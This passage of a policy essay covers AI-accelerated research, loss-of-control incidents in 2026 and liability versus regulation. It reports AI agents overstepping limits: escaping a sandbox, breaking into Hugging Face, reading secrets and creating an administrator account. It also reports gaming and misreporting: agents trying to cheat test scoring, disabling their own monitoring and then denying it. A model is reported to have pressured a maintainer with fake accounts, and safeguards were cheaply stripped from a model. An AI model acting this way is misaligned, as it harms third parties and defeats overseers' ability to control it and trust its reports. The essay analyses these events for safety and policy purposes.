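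The evidence for a ratio above 1 is also quite weak. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third rules out slowing growth. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, and their estimates depend on which neighbouring fields they included. Computing power grew rapidly during the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. The average λ of 1.40 is a hint of this, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast.

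Most estimates of the ratio leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so they could also be too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used essentially the same equation and found the evidence inconclusive.

### Whether computing power would run out first

The equation leaves out the computers that researchers need for their experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month. A million automated researchers in their place might choose much better experiments, but they could still run only 100 a month.

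In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the answer depends on how well additional research labour can substitute for scarce computing power. If it substitutes well, software progress could accelerate without new computers. If it substitutes poorly, a fixed stock of computers limits useful research effort no matter how many automated researchers there are. Software progress would then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that progress became easier as software improved. But if β were negative, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any automation. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of about 1 for β suggests that it is not.

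It is still unclear how well research labour can substitute for computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers may find ways to do this better.

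Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the accelerating case would take only about 16 days. To sustain that rate, companies would have to keep improving existing models instead of training a new one from scratch at every step, or make training much faster. They may also need new sources of data. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and quickly check whether they work, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results.

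### The evidence from late 2026

AI already does much of the work at leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

That is a remarkable increase, but the other 74% of the work still limits the pace. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The feedback model assumes full automation, so it doesn't describe these companies yet. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

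Google has reported using AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas, though more heavily for some tasks than others, according to Chan and colleagues. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, made a stronger claim in an interview published on 29 November, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be important without speeding up overall progress, for instance if it only made up for research getting harder. Kavukcuoglu also credited it with faster launches, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

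The most striking figures come from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen data after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results of 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

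AI doing more of the research could explain the change, but so could a one-off recovery from earlier problems at OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and could apply two years of human research all at once, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The break in the data coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but anyone who attributes the drop to automated research needs to rule it out. More data would help, because a one-off recovery should end, whereas a feedback loop should make the loss fall faster and faster until something limits it. METR's analysis fits a single straight line to the few models since February, which is too little data to tell the two apart.

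Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage.

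Capability can therefore jump while loss stays flat, and recent data suggest that loss may also shift without a matching shift in capability. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broad capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

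Capabilities have accelerated before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an acceleration that coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. The test for that measure allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. A claim that progress has sped up may therefore depend on which abilities a test measures, as well as on what caused the improvement.

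### From faster progress to faster harm

Even if AI research begins to accelerate itself, a failure will not necessarily spread faster. AI software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months improves by only about 1% during a 48-hour emergency response, or about 11% at ten times that pace. The people responding would therefore face much the same system throughout the emergency.

If AI sped up AI research, slower institutions would have much more trouble keeping up. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a regulation that took two years to write would take effect after what would now be 20 years of progress. Safety tests and emergency plans would also go out of date, perhaps before anyone had used them.

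Rapid progress can cause rapidly growing harm only if an AI system does something harmful. It may malfunction, someone may direct it to cause harm, or it may be misaligned, meaning it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. It also needs a way to affect the outside world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights how critical the systems around the AI are, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. A highly capable model that can only propose experiments to a human researcher has far fewer ways to cause a disaster than a less capable one that controls a power grid.

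Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which a single malfunction could cause bounded or strict loss of control. People might create this situation by giving capable systems broad permissions, which commercial competition encourages. A system might also gain access that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet during a test in 2026.

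How fast the harm then grows depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues expect that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity could both work at the speed of AI, so neither would necessarily gain an advantage. Defense is harder in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

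This sequence could break down at several points. AI may greatly surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to adapt. New technologies may still have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. AI could also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all these possibilities but still think the danger calls for urgent preparation.

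Automated research could also lead to a loss of control without any sudden event. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to understand them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Suppose it did so in January, and the company gave the new model access to customers' systems in June. The failure would have begun five months before any outside harm, and detection would already have taken up nearly all of the response time. By June, the company might have used the new model to train several others, so switching off the one that caused the harm would leave the rest running.

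## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about speed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face shut the agents out after about two and a half days, but OpenAI took another week to realise that they were its own. Both companies later published detailed accounts, with many events timed to the minute, so readers can see how the response time was spent.

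### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. They got online through weaknesses in an internal service for downloading software, then used leaked credentials and other weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. Many of them had tasks with no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6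 Sol, which is available to the public, accounted for roughly 5%, according to a summary with the same title as METR's report by Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators.

The table gives the main events in UTC. The times of the first and last recovered actions come from Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The other times come from OpenAI.

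| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over the download service |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt service |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovered |
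| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
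| 20 July | The two companies establish the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The accounts differ on some details. Hugging Face says the agents took control of an outside computer, which they used as a base, at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI says this happened at 08:30. Both date the entry into Hugging Face itself to 11 July, as does Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

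How long OpenAI took to respond depends on when the failure began. The last recovered action came about 58 hours after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI began stopping the runs eight and a half days after they obtained it. Counting from 26 May, the response took 54 days. The May activity came from earlier training runs, so it may be unfair to treat everything as one failure, but OpenAI trained the model that later led the attack during the weeks when agents had this unauthorised access.

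### Detection, decision and execution

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the attack. But the agents entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face didn't cut them off until Monday. Several of its security tools raised signals during the attack, but noze reports that nobody prioritized them highly enough to piece them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

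Closing one route at a time did not stop the agents, because they rebuilt their access each time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack, because the commercial AI models it first asked for help refused to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

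OpenAI had more warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it should not have been able to. The managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand its significance. On 27 June, investigators traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the download service as a message board. Despite this finding, the on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the test.

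After the outage, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the route the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by six minutes after midnight the agents had found another way out. This closely matches Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting a block before removing the cause. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

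The alert on 19 July was about the agents' ongoing attack on OpenAI's systems. Nobody began stopping the runs until five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took full control of a server and created an administrator account for themselves.

Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported all work with the research model's family shut down by 23 July. It then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. These models ran on OpenAI's own computers, where a shutdown should be easiest. The company is now building tools that can halt a whole category of tests at once.

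It has also set a time limit for decisions. If staff receive a severe alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. If they had applied this rule when the alert came on 19 July, they would have paused the runs at about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets. But that alert was about unusual use of credentials and might not have seemed severe at first.

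Neither company could handle the incident alone, because Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack it could see, and OpenAI, which could stop the agents, didn't know they had attacked anyone. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

### The safeguards that OpenAI left off

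OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had run them without the filters that normally block dangerous ones. It also left out the standard instructions telling a model to stay within bounds and a system in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen.

For response time, the most important missing safeguard was monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the agents in these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. An earlier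 alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on 27 June.

In tests after the incident, models with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The July agents' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same. It is more relevant to research inside AI companies, where developers often have good reasons to remove safeguards.

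### The harm, and whether it compounded

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or published software. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found that the attack had not affected customers' data, and that the agents had reached five datasets of solutions to hacking tests.

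Most of the 17,600 actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI had to rebuild a group of its own servers and paused part of the training of its newest models while it improved security.

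Harm compounded for a while, and the clearest evidence is the number of agents involved. METR's investigators found that one agent started a new message board on 8 July, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours. If that took four hours, the number doubled about every 43 minutes. At that rate it would have reached 1,200 in a little over seven hours. The board did attract roughly 1,200 agents, but this took several days and was partly due to OpenAI launching new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

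Together, these agents did things that one agent probably could not have done alone. When one found credentials or a way in, it posted them for the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, over 90% soon took part. METR's figures come from only six days at OpenAI's offices and cover a period that OpenAI chose, and the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. However, they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to work from.

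The agents' access to Hugging Face also grew rapidly, but in jumps rather than by steady doubling. They took eleven and a half hours to get from the first internal data to running their own commands, and under 13 more to get from a single server process to administrator-level control in several groups of servers. Cutting them off within 11 hours of the first theft would have limited the loss to some data and credentials. A response at 24 hours would have been too late to prevent administrator access but would have stopped them from copying source code early on 13 July. The actual response came at about 58 hours, too late to prevent either.

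The attack was already slowing when Hugging Face stopped it. The number of recovered actions peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, then fell to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Early on 12 July, many agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators that METR had identified, and METR could not find out why. Part of the slowdown therefore had nothing to do with anyone responding to the attack, and defenders cannot count on a repeat.

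The failure also outlasted the agents that began it, because ending a run did not remove the keys its agents had left in OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

In the weeks before 8 July, agents repeatedly went beyond their permissions, and OpenAI either failed to notice or failed to act. Agents probed the systems around them more often over time because training rewarded those that succeeded this way. But this growth was slower, and an organisation that responded within days could have dealt with it. Only about one day of the incident required a response within hours.

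### The Medicare breach and the British test

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

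At least two months therefore passed before the government could check its own systems. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. If the effects in Australia were minor, the harm went unreported for a long time without growing much. The delay was still dangerous because the government could not check whether the harm was growing.

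In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

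This case offers almost no evidence about escalation. The model already had internet access, so it didn't have to break out of anything. Its pressure on the maintainer suggests that it needed a person to accept the code, a slow step that the agents at Hugging Face did not face. The case does offer evidence about the model's tendencies. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

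By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list can't show how common such failures are, because it contains only those the company found and chose to publish. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in May and June, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face incident.

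On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the reason, when an agent weakens monitoring, every later failure takes longer to detect.

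### A warning or an ordinary security failure

OpenAI itself called the July incident a "warning shot". Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, uses the same phrase and adds that it might be the last one we get. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the incident as the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one.

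Others mainly blamed poor security. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes, the isolated environments used for such tests, are "notoriously insecure". She added that this one was not really sealed because it was connected to a service for downloading software. Willison (2026) cites Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face runs so much untrusted code that it gives attackers unusually many openings. noze attributes the worst of the damage to three ordinary configuration mistakes, including an account with far more power than it needed.

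In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's first announcement as public relations first and an apology second. A company selling AI can benefit from describing its models as dangerously capable. But marketing explains the tone of the announcement better than it explains the evidence. Hugging Face had reported an attack by autonomous agents before it knew whose they were, and OpenAI's later report included embarrassing facts, such as the decision not to stop the test on 27 June.

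The security critics can explain how the agents got out and why they ran for so long. Better separation between the agents and the download service might have prevented the whole incident. Every major delay came from people who were not monitoring, did not pass on what they knew or chose not to act. These explanations don't require a new theory of AI risk, and much of what happened resembles Knight Capital's failure to read 97 e-mails.

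Their account is less able to explain what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One agent hesitated, then continued when another posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part, but too few to stop the attack. When OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another within about a day, which an ordinary software fault would not do.

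However, "uncontrolled escalation" overstates what happened. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed little sign of trying to deceive people or avoid shutdown. OpenAI could still switch them off once it tried, so the incident meets only the broader definitions of loss of control. Similar but smaller episodes had happened before. Anthropic disclosed in April that a model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model e-mailed a researcher.

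Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by noze, offers a way to reconcile the two readings: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A neglected alert or an account with excessive permissions might have caused no harm for months when only human attackers were looking for such weaknesses. In July, hundreds of agents searching at once took less than a weekend to find them.

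## The case for acting before harm occurs

The case for acting in advance concerns failures that nobody could repair or pay for. The damage that OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 was less severe, since the companies involved could repair most of it and OpenAI could afford to pay for it. Supporters argue that the threat of having to pay damages deters a company too little when the harm could exceed what it can pay. They also argue that when harm would be permanent, it is worth waiting to learn more before taking the risk. Their third argument, the only one mainly about speed, is that lawmakers can't write rules in time once a fast failure has begun.

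### Harm larger than the company

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first point favours liability, because a developer knows more about its own model than a regulator does. The second and third favour regulation. A victim may not know whom to sue, as Hugging Face didn't in the week after it shut the agents out. The ability to pay may matter most, because the harm could far exceed what the company could pay.

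Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $500 million. A developer worth $10 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so it expects to pay only $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though the expected benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

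In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that people and companies take too little care, and do too much of a risky activity, when they could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. He also found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, where it pays however careful it was. In the example, suppose proper care costs $8 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, care lowers the company's expected payment from $10 million to $5 million, which isn't worth $8 million. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so care saves it the whole $10 million and is worth the cost.

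This helps only if proper care costs the company less than $10 million and a court can tell what proper care would have been. American courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. It argues that voluntary AI safety standards can already carry legal weight in this way. But someone must first work out those standards, and much of that work is unfinished for frontier models.

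A company worth $10 billion is also small for a leading AI developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, but that many AI startups could not. OpenAI was a harder case. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, and it has grown since, but that valuation is not money available to pay damages. Much of a startup's worth lies in algorithms, reputation and staff who can leave, and investors might flee after a disaster. The argument from inability to pay is therefore weak for a $20 billion accident at a technology giant, but strong for anything on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

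Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to find that inability to pay damages was not the AI industry's main problem. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the high cost of safety research that rivals can benefit from for free. If he is right, the threat of damages may not deter companies enough, even when they could pay in full.

### Insurance and punitive damages

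Insurance could make more money available to pay a court's judgment, but the company in the example wouldn't choose to buy enough. Full coverage at a fair price would cost $500 million, of which $490 million would go toward harm the company would otherwise never have to pay for. Weil (2026) therefore argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the law should make liability insurance compulsory. With their own money at stake, insurers would have a reason to inspect developers carefully and charge the riskier ones more.

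That depends on whether insurers can see how careful a developer is. If they can't, compulsory full cover makes matters worse in Shavell's model, because the company pays the same premium whatever it does and so takes no care at all. An insurer can check whether a developer monitors its agents, but it may struggle to judge whether staff will act on an alert.

Insurers also have limited money. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Added to the company's own $10 billion, this would raise the expected payment to $30 million, only 6% of the expected harm. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They estimate that five leading developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at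 most a thousandth of the harm in the example. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated. They point out that some policies already cover AI without naming it, and that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. These are good reasons to expect insurers to cover ordinary accidents. The largest accidents are harder to insure because of the size of the losses, and Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

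Weil accepts that insurers would not price extreme catastrophes correctly, because they couldn't pay for them. But he argues that precautions against smaller failures often work against catastrophes too. Stronger containment and closer monitoring would have helped at Hugging Face and would also help in much worse cases. To address the remaining risk, he suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, or having the government cover losses above a certain level. Kierans and colleagues note that the US nuclear scheme limits the industry's liability to the insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick compensation under this scheme, but the cap on payments doesn't limit the harm.

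Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that when a company causes a smaller harm, punitive damages should charge it for the catastrophe it risked. In the example, the company avoids paying for $490 million of the expected loss. If it also has a 10% chance of a near miss, a small accident that could have become the disaster, an award of $4.9 billion for the near miss would make up the difference. If the chance is only 1%, the award would have to be $49 billion, which the company couldn't pay.

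The proposal therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Fast failures may produce few near misses, since a failure that nobody can stop partway tends to do its full damage. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would give companies a confusing signal about what to fix. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe.

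Heavier liability can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Regulation doesn't fully solve the problem either because, as Shavell notes, a company that follows every safety rule still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may do too much of the risky activity.

Supporters of liability disagree about how much to rely on it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Judging by the figures, liability and insurance could meet much of the need for accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars. For larger accidents, they need support from government money, very large shared funds or rules that apply in advance.

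### What waiting is worth

Permanent harm gives society a reason to delay even if the company responsible could pay for the damage. Suppose a new use of AI would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing a permanent loss of 150. The value of adopting it depends on what people learn and when they can still change their decision.

| Choice | Average value |
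|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to reverse it | 5 |
| Wait one period and find out whether it is dangerous | 9 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 |
| Adopt now, discover any danger in the first period and stop before the loss | 19 |

Adopting now brings 20 in benefits, minus an expected loss of 15. If society waits and learns whether the technology is safe, it gives up the first 10 in benefits but earns the second 10 in the 90% of cases where the technology is safe, and avoids the loss in the rest. If society waits and learns nothing, adopting would then bring a benefit of 10 against an expected loss of 15, so the best choice would be never to adopt.

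The value of waiting therefore depends on what people learn during the delay. In this example, waiting is better than immediate adoption only if it has more than about a 71% chance of revealing a danger if there is one. A delay that researchers use for thorough testing might meet that threshold, but a pause in which nobody studies the system wouldn't.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled the same choice for a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. Each year without one makes society more confident that the technology is safe. A sector should switch when

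extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if the technology will cause one, η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and L is the value of what the sector would then lose. As μ falls, more sectors should switch to the technology, beginning with those where it could do the least damage.

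In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would be about 8%. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, their equations imply that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If the advantage is 1.8 points a year, the first should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress is a reason for more caution in the most dangerous sectors.

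These dates depend on guesses about the danger, so they are not forecasts, and the model would give quite different ones if, for example, fewer sectors got stuck. The model is more useful for showing that companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax could slow adoption across all sectors, but it can't make them adopt in the right order if the uses that are most dangerous to society are also the safest for the companies. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can be better to let low-risk sectors choose freely and keep the technology out of high-risk ones until it has a longer safety record.

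### If only use reveals the danger

In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption, but they leave learning from early use to future research. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance assessments can't reliably predict harms that appear only in real deployment. If so, society learns nothing by waiting, and the value of waiting in the example falls from 9 to 0.

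This objection is serious, but it assumes that people can stop in time. If r is the chance that they discover the danger and reverse course before the permanent loss, adopting now is worth 5 + 14r. That is better than waiting, even if waiting would reveal everything, when r is above about 29%. But if the permanent loss is 1,000 instead of 150, r must be above about 90%. The worse the possible harm, the more reliable the emergency stop must be to justify learning by use.

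A failure that escalates within hours leaves less time to reverse course, so r is lower. OpenAI's response in July took more than a week, so it doesn't support a figure anywhere near 90% for a failure that does permanent damage in a weekend.

A limited trial can provide some of the lessons of use at lower risk. Suppose a trial at one-tenth of full scale earns 1 in the first period, reveals any danger and limits the loss to 15. The trial is worth 8.5, nearly as much as the best possible wait. But if the harm spreads beyond the trial and causes the full loss of 150, the trial is worth −5. Limited use answers the objection well only when containment works, and containment failed in OpenAI's July tests.

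### Rules written after a fast failure

A legislature usually needs months or years to pass a law, so a failure that did its damage over three weeks would be over before any new rule took effect, just as one that doubled every few hours would. The new rule could still prevent a second failure, as many safety rules do. The argument for writing it beforehand is strongest when the first failure would do more harm than society could bear.

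Kolt argues for acting early mostly because harms from AI can come as a surprise. He borrows the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. AI systems can gain abilities their developers didn't expect, he argues, and new harms can appear just as suddenly. He therefore wants regulators to prepare for large-scale harm before they know its exact form. He recommends that they use several unrelated methods, so that one mistaken assumption doesn't defeat them all. He also wants them to choose methods they can scale up, keep testing new ones, and give the worst outcomes more weight when they compare costs and benefits.

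The last recommendation is the most open to dispute. Someone can always imagine a worse outcome, so without estimating how likely that outcome is, the principle could justify almost any restriction. Kolt's argument also applies to slow failures. A harm that took five years to develop could still surprise everyone, though lawmakers would have time to respond once they noticed it.

*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, emphasizes speed more because people can copy AI systems quickly and cheaply. It describes an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model gave advice on recreating a deadly flu virus, which the original had refused to do. Arbel, Tokson and Lin estimate that anyone could download a leading open-weight model of the time in little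 more than an hour. If a law were passed a year later, it could punish people for using the copies but couldn't recall them.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that existing legal doctrine is poorly suited to highly capable AI, and that governments should regulate the technology itself, starting with research and development. Acemoglu and Lensman would instead restrict it sector by sector. The July incident supports starting with research and development, since rules for hospitals or banks would not have applied to a developer's own tests. But rules on research also affect far more harmless work. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AI's potential benefits are enormous and that nobody knows the costs or benefits for certain.

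Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. Weil reports that supporters of private oversight argue that governments understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep pace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) answers part of this argument by saying that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, because they can also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. The report adds that early choices tend to last, which is a reason to build in safety from the start but also means a bad early rule could be hard to remove.

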